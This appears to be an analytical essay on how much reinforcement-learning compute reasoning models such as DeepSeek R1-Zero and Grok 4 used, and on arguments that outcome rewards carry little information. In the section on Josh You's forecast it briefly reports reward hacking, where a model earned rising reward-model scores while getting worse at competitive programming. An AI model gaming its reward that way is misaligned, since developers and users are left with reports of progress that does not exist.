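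Erdil thus overestimated the cost of the R1-Zero run by a factor of about 5, and the FLOP it used by a factor of between 40 and 100. The FLOP error is larger because he also overestimated utilisation. DeepSeek's figures imply utilisation of roughly 1% to 3%, assuming the same peak chip speed. That is below even the 5% he had dismissed as unrealistic, and at the bottom of the range in Denain and Wu's appendix.

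DeepSeek's schedule may explain why utilisation was so low. It generated 8,192 attempts at a time, split them into 16 batches and updated the model once on each batch. The run had 650 of these cycles in 198 hours, or one every 18 minutes. At 50 tokens per second, a 32,768-token attempt takes 11 minutes to generate, while a 4,000-token attempt takes 80 seconds. Most chips would probably have had little to do while the longest attempts finished. Even at the start of a cycle, the 512 chips had only 16 attempts each, and a chip uses little of its arithmetic capacity when it generates so few texts at once. DeepSeek used a faster generation method partly to shorten the wait for the longest attempts. Its software also moved models out of the chips' memory between phases, which takes time. DeepSeek doesn't say how much each of these lowered utilisation, so this explanation is partly guesswork.

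R1-Zero suggests that RL can change a model substantially even when the FLOP ratio is small. During the run, its AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent in its reasoning. The KL penalty can't have constrained the model much, because its coefficient was only 0.001 and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. The penalty therefore discouraged rapid change but set no fixed limit on how far the model could move from its base over the whole run.

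DeepSeek's explanation for why this worked is that V3's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model could already write plausible solutions for RL to find and reinforce. This gives more support to the view that RL mostly selects among patterns the model already has.

### Two models with very little RL

Josh You also looked at two reasoning models from companies that had disclosed more than OpenAI. Nvidia reported that the RL stage for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a model with 253 billion parameters, took 140,000 hours on H100 chips. That comes to about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP under his assumption of 30% utilisation. Nvidia had derived the model from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the RL stage used about 0.4% as much compute as training the original model.

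In chip-hours, Nvidia's RL stage was almost the same size as the whole R1 project. Its ratio of RL to pretraining compute is much lower than R1's because its base model took much more compute to train. Willison's *DeepSeek v3* gives 30.8 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many as for V3. A low ratio can therefore reflect a large pretraining run as much as a small RL effort. The FLOP figure for Nvidia's RL is less certain than the chip-hours because it depends on utilisation, and would be a tenth as large if utilisation were 3%.

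Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, with 14 billion parameters, is a more extreme case. Its RL stage lasted 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight attempts at each, for a total of 46,080 attempts. Josh You estimated 10,000 tokens per attempt from a graph, which gives 460 million tokens and, at 6N FLOP per token, about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is less than 0.01% of its pretraining compute.

| Model and source of the figures | RL compute in FLOP | Ratio in FLOP | Ratio in chip-hours |
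|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, Erdil's estimate | 6 × 10²³ | about 20% | about 20% |
| R1-Zero, from DeepSeek's later figures | roughly 10²² | 0.2% to 0.5% | 3.8% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 1.5 × 10²³ | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 4 × 10¹⁹ | under 0.01% | not known |

Both models did well on benchmarks, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra's scores were comparable to those of R1 and o1. These results don't prove that strong reasoning needs almost no RL, because Nvidia had already trained its model on R1's reasoning, and Microsoft had fine-tuned its model on reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini before the RL stage. Copying reasoning takes little compute. Erdil estimated that R1's final fine-tuning set contained only about 6.4 billion tokens, and he concluded that a limited amount of such text is enough to turn a base model into a competent reasoner.

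A company at the frontier has no stronger model to copy from, so it has to find out what works through RL. That makes R1 a better guide to o1 than either of these models, though R1 may also have had some help from other companies' models. DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add them deliberately.

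Despite their similar benchmark scores, R1 and o1 could easily have differed tenfold in RL compute, in either direction. In You's view, o1 was probably the larger model, because it cost much more to run, and a larger model needs more FLOP for every RL token. DeepSeek's shortage of chips gave it a reason to train efficiently, while OpenAI had more experience with reasoning models.

### Amodei's statement and the forecast of convergence

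The main statement from inside a leading American company came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in a January 2025 essay that "the amount being spent on the second, RL stage is small for all players." He wrote that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough to produce huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

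Josh You wasn't sure whether the smaller amounts referred to particular models or were just illustrations. Amodei presumably had to guess what his competitors were spending, but he knew what Anthropic was spending, and the passage is hard to reconcile with any leading company already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on an RL run. Josh You estimated that such a sum would buy more than 10²⁶ FLOP, by scaling up from the cost and compute of V3's pretraining. At the utilisation that DeepSeek's later figures imply, the same money would buy perhaps a tenth as much RL compute.

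In May 2025, Josh You used these clues to forecast how long RL compute could keep growing so fast. If it continued to grow tenfold every few months, as it seemed to have done between o1 and o3, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year. Its growth would then have to slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole.

The slowdown occurs because RL becomes a larger share of the total training cost. When RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL makes the whole run only 9% more expensive. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the whole run five and a half times as expensive, which no company can do every few months.

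You's starting assumption was that the frontier of RL was near R1, at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP on Erdil's estimate. The largest training runs, such as xAI's Grok 3, exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, a gap of about 170 times. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up in roughly 8 to 15 months, even with the largest runs growing fourfold a year. You's conclusion was that RL compute and the compute of the largest runs would probably converge by 2026.

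The growth rate was based on a single jump between two releases by one company. The estimate of the starting point looks less reliable in hindsight. Josh You thought RL was probably not many orders of magnitude behind the frontier because R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra had both used more than 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek's later figures put R1-Zero nearer 10²², and Llama-Nemotron Ultra exceeds 10²³ only if its utilisation was high. If o3's RL was also much smaller than he supposed, RL would take months longer to converge with the frontier in FLOP. But o3 may have used far more RL than R1, and the public evidence at the time was not enough to tell.

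The forecast is more plausible when measured in chip-hours. At 30% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 90 million hours on H100s, some 600 times as many as the R1 project used. At You's growth rates, RL would close that gap in about 10 to 19 months. Chip-hours are the more relevant unit because the forecast is about what companies can afford. RL could therefore take up half the chips in a final training run, and reach You's ceiling, while still using far fewer FLOP than pretraining. Figures that developers disclosed from December 2025 onwards allow a partial check on the forecast.

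Josh You didn't assume that developers would manage to scale this far. RL needs difficult, varied problems with answers that can be scored, and companies might struggle to find, write or generate enough of them. He was also highly uncertain whether the training would carry over to less clear-cut work outside mathematics and coding. DeepSeek had already run into similar limits with R1. Guo and colleagues hadn't done much large-scale RL on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long. They also used rewards from a model of human preferences for only the last 400 steps of R1's training, since more steps could lead to reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing what the designer intended). In one of their tests, the reward model's scores kept rising while the model being trained got worse at competitive programming.

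Research overhead was You's other main concern, because developers may have to run many experiments to find out which problems and reward models work. Even the relatively open companies had published nothing on how much compute those experiments used. He expected the amount to shrink relative to the final run as the methods matured. If it stayed high, RL would have less room to grow than the final runs alone suggested, because the experiments would use chips that the final runs also needed.

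Slower growth in compute wouldn't necessarily mean slower progress, since better data or algorithms might have produced most of the improvement up to then. Josh You also gave some weight to the optimism of OpenAI's researchers and Amodei, who knew what their next models could do. He thought it very likely that reasoning models could go beyond o3 in both scale and capability.

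## July 2025: xAI's claim about Grok 4

On 9 July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 and said it had used RL on a scale that no developer had claimed before. In May, Josh You had forecast that RL would catch up with the largest training runs by 2026, and if xAI's claim was right, one company had reached that scale within two months of his forecast.

xAI made the claim in several versions, and they don't all mean the same thing. In its written announcement, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company described using Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, for RL "at pretraining scale". It added that the run used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously", without giving a baseline. The text doesn't state that RL compute equalled pretraining compute. "At pretraining scale" could also mean that xAI used as many chips as it had for pretraining, but for less time.

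The claim of parity comes from a slide at the start of the launch livestream. Grok 4's pretraining bar was level with Grok 3's, and its RL bar was about as tall as its pretraining bar. *xAI's Grok 4* (Lambert, 2025) describes the slide as showing ten times the RL compute of Grok 3's reasoning version. Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, talked on stage of putting all 200,000 GPUs into RL, with ten times more compute than any other model, according to a machine transcript of the livestream (Metacast, *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!*, 2025). OpenAI hadn't published a figure for o3, so his comparison with other models was presumably a guess.

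Press reports gave different versions of the claim. The Information reported that Grok 4 used ten times Grok 3's RL compute, while Buntz (2025), in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*, reported that it used ten times any rival's. Others did not limit the increase to RL. Microsoft wrote of a tenfold leap in "training scale" over Grok 3, and *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* applied the increase to the processing power for all of training. Musk had encouraged this reading by saying that training grew by an order of magnitude with each generation. But a tenfold increase in total training compute contradicts xAI's slide. If pretraining took 100 units for both models and RL rose from 10 to 100, the total rose from 110 to 200, or only 1.8 times as much.

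### Could RL have matched pretraining?

Lambert pointed out that the slide had no labels on its y-axis and warned against treating it as precise. Without a unit, readers can't tell whether the two bars compare FLOP or time on chips. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI training compute, thought the slide almost certainly meant time on chips, because chips do much less arithmetic per hour during RL.

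Nesov estimated that Grok 3's pretraining used roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming no more than about 100,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation, or about 216 million chip-hours. To estimate RL compute, he used xAI's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Processing input is computationally similar to pretraining, and generating output is similar to generating RL attempts. A provider pays for chips by the hour, so the fivefold price gap may mean that chips do a fifth as much computation per hour when generating output. If Grok 4's RL used as many chip-hours as pretraining, it would then have used about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20% of pretraining compute. Elsewhere Nesov used a gap of three to four times, which gives 25% to 33%.

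Prices are a rough guide, since they also depend on profit margins and competition. The calculation also treats all of RL as generation, which accounts for 2 of every 8 FLOP under the 8N rule. If generation is five times less efficient than pretraining and updates are equally efficient, those 8 FLOP take 2 × 5 + 6 = 16 units of time instead of 8, making RL half as efficient as pretraining overall. But if a run discards as many tokens as the one in *Divergent Paths*, where generation took 89% of the FLOP, RL is 4.6 times less efficient than pretraining, close to Nesov's figure.

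| Assumption about RL's efficiency | Gap with pretraining | RL-to-pretraining ratio in FLOP at equal chip-hours | RL compute in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price gap applies to generation only, and the model trains on every token | 2 times | 50% | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Middle of the ranges Epoch AI uses for other developers | 2.3 times | 44% | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Price gap applies to all of RL | 5 times | 20% | 6 × 10²⁵ |
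| DeepSeek's figures for R1-Zero | 8 to 19 times | 5% to 13% | 1.6 to 4 × 10²⁵ |

Even the lowest of these figures is over a thousand times R1-Zero's RL compute and about three quarters of the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for all of GPT-4's training. So if the slide was accurate in chip-hours, Grok 4's RL was very large by earlier standards, though it probably still used far fewer FLOP than its pretraining.

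Given when xAI got its chips, parity was feasible but tight. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Colossus came online with 100,000 GPUs in September 2024 and, according to xAI, passed 200,000 only in May 2025. At that size the cluster provides 4.8 million chip-hours a day, so matching 216 million would take 45 days. xAI had at most about ten weeks with the full cluster before the launch, and it also needed chips for other work. Musk said at the launch that xAI had built Grok 4 on version six of its foundation model and was already training version seven, which would be finished within weeks. Some of the RL may have happened earlier, on fewer chips.

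Parity in FLOP looks much harder to reach. If RL ran at 8% utilisation, a fifth of Nesov's figure for pretraining, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take all 200,000 chips about 217 days, but xAI released Grok 4 only 142 days after Grok 3. At 20% utilisation, half the pretraining figure, the run would take 87 days, which is possible only if RL had most of the cluster for most of the spring.

The slide also implies that Grok 3's RL used a tenth as much compute as pretraining, if Grok 4's RL equalled pretraining and was ten times Grok 3's. On Nesov's figures, that is about 22 million chip-hours, or $43 million at $2 an hour. This seems to conflict with what Amodei wrote a month before Grok 3's release, that every company's spending on RL was small. He may not have known what xAI was doing, he may have considered $43 million small, or the slide's proportions may have been only approximate.

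### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI put Grok 4's total training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which made it the largest known training run at the time. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It started from what was known about Grok 3's training and made assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. It warned that xAI's statements were often vague and that the estimates were very uncertain. In describing its method, Epoch AI gave one total for Grok 4 and no separate figure for RL.

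The totals for Grok 4 don't seem to include as much compute for RL as for pretraining. A mid-2025 table by Epoch AI lists Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If Grok 4 used the same amount for pretraining and as much again for RL, its total would be around 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The gap between Epoch AI's estimates for the two models leaves room for RL worth less than 10% of pretraining, though Epoch AI may have made them at different times and on different assumptions. The total of 246 million chip-hours doesn't seem to include equal RL compute either, since it is only 30 million more than Nesov's figure for pretraining alone.

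I would not rely much on that gap either, because Epoch AI's two totals for Grok 4 are hard to reconcile. Doing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million H100-hours requires the chips to average about 57% of their peak 16-bit speed, whereas Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% for other developers' pretraining. If xAI used 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed, the figure would be a more plausible 28%, but RL at low utilisation would lower the average. The totals are useful for judging the scale of the whole project, but not how xAI divided it.

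### What the extra RL bought

xAI's own chart of Grok 4's accuracy during training gives the most direct evidence. The test was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by subject experts. In the Metacast transcript, an xAI researcher explains that the model began in single digits and could answer about a quarter of the questions by the end of RL, without tools. With tools such as a code interpreter and web search, it reached about 40%. Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model in parallel and uses roughly ten times as much compute to answer, scored 50.7% on the text-only questions. About half of the headline score therefore came from tools and extra compute at the time of answering.

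Grok 4's test results were mixed. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measured 24% on the same exam, which is consistent with xAI's figure for Grok 4 without tools. It also ranked Grok 4 first overall, narrowly ahead of o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, xAI reported 15.9%, nearly double the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But on FrontierMath, a set of difficult unpublished mathematics problems, Epoch AI's preliminary result was 12% to 14%, below the 19% of OpenAI's smaller o4-mini.

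The non-profit METR also evaluated Grok 4 (METR, 2025). It measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, based on how long a skilled person would need. Grok 4 succeeded half the time on tasks of about 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. At an 80% success rate, the figures were about 15 minutes for Grok 4 and 20 for o3.

Lambert reports that an early leaderboard of user preferences ranked Grok 4 near the middle, far below what its benchmarks suggested. He found it less pleasant to use than some older models and thought xAI had tuned it too heavily for benchmarks. It did well at searching, though. When he asked for a list of his own articles from the previous two years, it found far more of the correct links than OpenAI's Deep Research.

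A lot of RL on problems with checkable answers might produce this pattern. So might choosing training problems with benchmarks in mind, or putting less effort into making the model pleasant to talk to. One release isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, because xAI changed several things at once. Besides increasing RL compute, it extended its checkable training problems from mainly mathematics and coding to many more subjects. It also trained Grok 4 to use tools, whereas Grok 3 used them without such training.

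xAI's claim to have made training six times more compute-efficient complicates matters further. If each unit of compute taught the model six times as much, Grok 4's RL was worth up to 60 times Grok 3's, and the gains look rather small. If the chips simply did six times as much arithmetic per hour, ten times the FLOP would have taken less than twice the chip-hours. xAI didn't explain which it meant.

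A proper test of RL's effect would train several copies of one base model on the same problems with the same tools, give each copy a different amount of RL, and compare them using the same amount of compute to answer questions. xAI's accuracy chart comes closest, but it follows a single run. Outsiders also can't check how closely the training problems resembled the exam. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives the company a score of zero on disclosure of how it acquires data.

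xAI's researchers did describe one reason why returns might fall, which resembles Josh You's worry about the supply of problems. They said that hard problems with a reliable way to mark the answer become scarcer as the model improves.

### How commentators used the claim

The Information treated the tenfold increase as further evidence that companies were shifting their effort from pretraining to post-training. Nesov thought Grok 4 might be a substantially new kind of model, whose safety properties would be unusually informative to study. On this view, RL was no longer a small addition to pretraining, at least in compute. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until recently most language models used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training.

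Others took the same slide as bad news for RL. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that xAI had supposedly raised RL compute to the level of pretraining without an overwhelming improvement. Charles Foster, another commentator, had considered the coming growth of RL compute an easy argument for faster AI progress, but thought Grok 4 weakened that argument somewhat.

Josh You disagreed that rapid progress from RL was over. He thought other companies were increasing compute as they improved their data and algorithms, while xAI may have increased it before its data and algorithms were ready and got low returns. Epoch AI's account of GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, fits this explanation. Epoch argues that OpenAI scaled post-training on a smaller model because scaling further would have required more experiments, time and training problems than it had. Lambert also saw no sign that RL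 was close to its limit.

The pessimistic argument is weaker than it looks, because it depends on how much RL xAI actually did. If RL used 20% as many FLOP as pretraining, Grok 4 is little evidence of what happens when the two are equal. Grok 4's gain should also be compared with the gains from tenfold increases in RL compute elsewhere. On the trend in OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3, one tenfold increase should raise accuracy by one more step, and Grok 4's improvement over Grok 3 seems roughly consistent with that.

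If Grok 4's RL already took as many chip-hours as its pretraining, xAI could no longer scale up RL quickly at little extra cost, whatever the ratio of RL to pretraining FLOP.

xAI's claim is much weaker evidence about whether RL had changed the model's motives. xAI published no measure of how far Grok 4 had moved from its base model. The antisemitic posts that Grok made that week don't show what heavy RL does either, since they came before the launch and Buntz attributes them to Grok 3.

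### Later Grok models

xAI has since described its RL in general terms. For xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), released in November, the company reused Grok 4's RL infrastructure to improve style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. This extended large-scale RL from problems with checkable answers to qualities that are much harder to score.

In July 2026, xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 GPUs and had "scaled reinforcement learning" with an emphasis on getting more intelligence from each token. Cursor, the coding company that helped train it, says the RL used problems that even frontier models fail to solve, and that some environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. According to NeuronFeed, a news aggregator, the training covered hundreds of thousands of tasks, and attempts could run for hours.

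xAI does not appear to have published an RL-to-pretraining ratio for either model. The Grok 4 conversion wouldn't carry over to Grok 4.5 in any case. Nvidia's newer systems let many chips share a large pool of memory, which makes generation more efficient for big models, so equal chip-hours would probably mean a smaller gap in FLOP.

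## Autumn 2025: the argument that outcome rewards carry little information

In autumn 2025, Toby Ord of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative offered a reason to expect poor returns from RL at any company. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he argues that moving from pretraining to RL cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

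Ord starts with pretraining, where the text supplies the correct next token at every position. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so specifying one takes about 16 bits if all are equally likely. Accounting for how common each token is lowers this to about 11 bits. A model already trained on a lot of text can predict much of what comes next, and Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining.

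In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model writes a whole attempt and then gets at most one bit of information from the reward. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. Ord therefore takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable minimum for a long reasoning episode, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token.

Longer tasks make this worse because the reward stays at one bit while the number of tokens grows. METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens, including input, for each task in one of its test suites. Ord guesses that about a million of those would be output, so training on such tasks would yield less than one bit per million generated tokens. He also quotes Steve Newman, who says that a model learning to manage month-long projects would get one bit a month.

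| Tokens per episode | Most bits per token from a pass-or-fail reward | Shortfall if pretraining gives 3 bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 3,000 times |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 30,000 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 3,000,000 times |

The figure of 3 bits per token is the least certain number here. Ord checks it against GPT-4's size, which he puts at 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens, and finds about 3 bits of storage per token. But this calculation counts about 30 bits for each parameter. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article by the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and colleagues at his new company, Thinking Machines Lab, cites research in which networks stored only about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have stored about 0.2 bits per training token, which is still 2,000 times the most that RL could supply with episodes of 10,000 tokens. The gap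 would be wider per chip-hour than per token, because generating text uses chips inefficiently.

The rewards for the 5.3 million attempts by DeepSeek's R1-Zero carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. V3's pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens supplied about 44 trillion bits at Ord's rate, roughly 8 million times as many. Yet R1-Zero's AIME accuracy rose fivefold during the run, so bits are not a simple measure of learning.

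Ord acknowledges that RL has worked. He notes that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that the actual amount may be much lower in either kind of training, and that some bits are more useful than others. He still thinks a millionfold gap is large enough to matter, and he expects it to show up mainly as a lack of breadth.

### Why an attempt yields at most one bit

The one-bit limit follows from the definition of information. An event with probability q carries −log2(q) bits when it happens, so a one-in-two event carries 1 bit and a one-in-four event carries 2. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a pass carries −log2(p) bits and a fail carries −log2(1−p). Weighting each by how often it occurs gives the average information per attempt, known as the binary entropy:

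H(p) = −p·log2(p) − (1−p)·log2(1−p)

The slope of this curve is log2((1−p)/p), which is positive when p is below one half and negative when p is above it. H therefore peaks at p = 0.5, where it equals 1 bit. At p = 0.01, a pass carries 6.6 bits but happens only once in a hundred attempts, while each failure carries about 0.014 bits. The average is 0.066 + 0.014, or about 0.08 bits per attempt.

One might object that each update changes billions of parameters, so it could surely carry more than one bit. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post, takes up an exchange between the researchers Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Aryaman Arora on this point. Thinking Machines Lab gives a short proof that the size of the update doesn't help. In the simplest algorithms, the update from one attempt is

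G = S · A

S is the direction in parameter space that would make the attempt more likely, and A is the advantage, the weight that depends on the score (+1.73 or −0.58 in the earlier example with eight attempts). The training program can compute S before the attempt is scored. Only A depends on the reward, so G can't contain more information about what the task rewards than A does. If A can take B different values, G contains at most log2(B) bits of that information, however large the model is.

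The rewards for a group of attempts can carry more than one bit in total. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit for k attempts at k times the entropy of one reward, which is 6.5 bits for eight attempts at a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time. *sft v rl* gives a tighter limit of log2(k+1), or 3.2 bits for eight attempts, which is the most that a count of the successes could carry. GRPO also uses which attempts succeeded, so the looser limit seems right for it.

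### Pass rates and problems of middling difficulty

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had been unimpressed by Grok 4's gains, thought that Ord's kind of argument covered only half the problem. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *bits per sample*, he writes the information learned per FLOP as samples per FLOP multiplied by bits per sample. Long episodes reduce the samples per FLOP, and a low pass rate reduces the bits per sample.

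Patel's example is a model that has to complete "The sky is". In supervised learning, the text supplies the answer, "blue", and training makes the model more likely to produce it. With a pass-or-fail reward, the model might try "halcyon", then "serendipity", and fail on much of its vocabulary before it guesses correctly. The table compares supervised learning with pass-or-fail rewards at different pass rates. The last column, calculated from the pass rate, shows the share of groups of eight attempts that contain both passes and fails, which are the only groups GRPO can learn from.

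| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the correct answer | Bits from a pass or fail | Groups of eight that GRPO can learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 16.6 | 0.0002 | 0.008% |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.01 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 | 57% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 | 57% |

On average, the pass-or-fail reward can never carry more information than the answer itself, because anyone who knows the correct token also knows whether the guess was right. The reward appears to carry more at 90% because, as a reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast's site pointed out, the second column gives the surprise at one particular answer while the third gives an average over outcomes. A fair comparison uses averages for both. If a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, seeing the correct token yields 1.49 bits on average, while learning whether the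 first guess was right yields 1 bit.

Patel argues that a model trained from scratch would spend most of its training at low pass rates. Scaling laws suggest that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute. Going from 0.001% to 0.01% would then take as much compute as going from 1% to 10%, and RL would use most of its compute at pass rates where rewards carry almost no information. The updates would also be erratic, because most batches would contain no successes and the few that did would produce huge changes.

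But nobody trains a language model from scratch with RL. As Patel says, pretraining and long chains of thought both raise the pass rate before RL starts, so his argument is mainly a reason to do a lot of pretraining first. It also explains why RL seems mostly to bring out abilities the base model already has.

Developers therefore look for problems that the current model solves some of the time. An attempt at a problem with a 1% pass rate takes as much compute as an equally long attempt at one with a 50% pass rate, but it yields a twelfth as much information, and GRPO would discard 92% of its groups of eight attempts. The right problems change as the model improves, so Patel considers the order of training problems very important in RL. Self-play in games such as Go adjusts the difficulty automatically, since a player who faces a near-equal opponent wins about half the time.

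Choosing problems this way fixes only the second term in Patel's formula. A better model needs harder problems to keep its pass rate near 50%, and harder problems usually take more tokens. Developers could train on shorter tasks instead, but Ord notes that the model will already be good at many of these, so the rewards will carry less information. This is a particular problem for reliability, because a company that wants an agent to succeed 99.9% of the time has to train on tasks where a typical attempt yields only 0.01 to 0.08 bits.

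### Small adapters as a test

If RL supplies so little information, a model should need very few adjustable parameters to store it. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains a small adapter alongside it. LoRA replaces each weight matrix W with W + γBA, where γ is a constant and B and A are thin matrices whose shorter dimension is called the rank. At rank 1, the smallest possible, an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, or 0.04% of the model's total.

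Schulman and his colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems, with a reward for correct answers. They avoided Qwen models for this experiment because Qwen's pretraining data was known to improve its maths, which would have made it harder to see what the model had learned from RL. For each adapter size and for full training, they tried a range of learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment, and compared the best result from each. The rank-1 adapters did as well as full training.

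The harder of the two sets had about 10,000 problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits, and the adapter had almost ten times that many parameters. A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B gave the same result, including on AIME problems outside the training set. The models learned to backtrack and check their work with either adapters or full training. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, small adapters fell behind once the dataset was too big for them.

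*Tina* also supports the finding. It applied LoRA during RL to a model with 1.5 billion parameters and got results competitive with those of other RL-trained reasoning models built on the same base model.

This is good evidence that RL on mathematics needs little storage. It isn't evidence that RL uses compute poorly, because the small adapters and the fully trained models learned from the same attempts. It also doesn't show that the one-bit limit explains why small adapters are enough. The task might require only a small change to the model, however much information the rewards carry.

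Results from Morris and colleagues, who tested much smaller adapters, give some support to this last explanation. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on grade-school maths problems, changing only 13 parameters (26 bytes). Its accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, compared with 83% for supervised fine-tuning with the same number of parameters.

The run used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the data. Its 90,000 rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits, but the 13 parameters could store only 208. The improvement therefore required very little of the available information, so the amount of information that rewards can carry did not limit the model's improvement.

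Several caveats apply to the 13-parameter result. Elsewhere in the paper, the model already scores 88% on these problems before this training, so some of the 15-point gain may come from learning the expected format or writing longer answers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and only its style had to change. On an average of six maths benchmarks, most of them harder, training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the gain from full training. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen for the same performance, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. The experiments covered only maths.

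A 2026 Stanford course project, Gernitis's *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, tested the information-based explanation more directly. Gernitis reasoned that if small adapters work because outcome rewards carry few bits, then rewards that carry more bits should require larger adapters. He trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with one reward per attempt, with one per reasoning step, and with one per token, supplied by a larger teacher model. In all three cases, rank-1 adapters did about as well as full training. With one reward per attempt, the adapter scored 55.0% and full training scored 55.3%.

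Gernitis's conclusion that his result falsifies the capacity explanation seems too strong. Each run had only 1,600 attempts of at most 1,536 tokens, so even a run with per-token rewards had at most about 2.5 million of them. A rank-1 adapter for a model of this size has roughly a million parameters and might hold most of what the model could learn in such a short run. He also tested on only 100 problems, too few to reliably detect a difference of several percentage points. Still, the success of small adapters with outcome rewards is weaker support for Ord's argument because small adapters can also succeed with dense rewards.

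### Whether the few bits are worth more

Perhaps the most obvious objection to Ord is that a bit of information about whether code works is worth more than a bit about how a stranger phrased a comment online. Ord and Patel both accept this. Patel adds that pretraining text rarely includes the thinking behind the work, so it can't teach a model how to correct its own mistakes. But he replies that these valuable bits are still available only when the model's pass rate is within a narrow range.

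Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, develops the objection in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). He had at first agreed with Ord's reasoning, but could not use it to explain why RL on language models works so quickly. RL can take a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred to a few thousand steps. It sometimes produces large gains in ten steps, while pretraining achieves almost nothing in that many.

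Millidge's best evidence comes from comparing RL with fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts. Fine-tuning uses much the same text as RL, but the model gets a training signal from every token. If bits per token determined how fast a model learned, fine-tuning should easily outperform RL, but he says it does worse in practice.

He explains this in terms of signal and noise. Suppose a successful solution to a maths problem contains 4,000 tokens. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce all of them, though most of the choices in the solution, such as "so" rather than "therefore", have nothing to do with getting the right answer. RL compares successes with failures. A useful step appears more often in the successes, so its effect builds up over many attempts, while "so" and "therefore" appear about equally in both and their effects largely cancel out. Morris and colleagues give the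 same explanation for why RL works with so few parameters.

Millidge calls the single bit "all signal", which is true of the reward, but an update from one attempt is still mostly noise because GRPO gives every token in the attempt the same weight. In *Eric Jang*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, Patel describes the difficulty as working out which of 100,000 or more tokens led to the right answer. Averaging over more attempts reduces the noise, but longer episodes contain more irrelevant choices and take more compute to repeat. Millidge acknowledges in a footnote that the variance may be high and that whether RL or next-token training works better probably depends on the circumstances.

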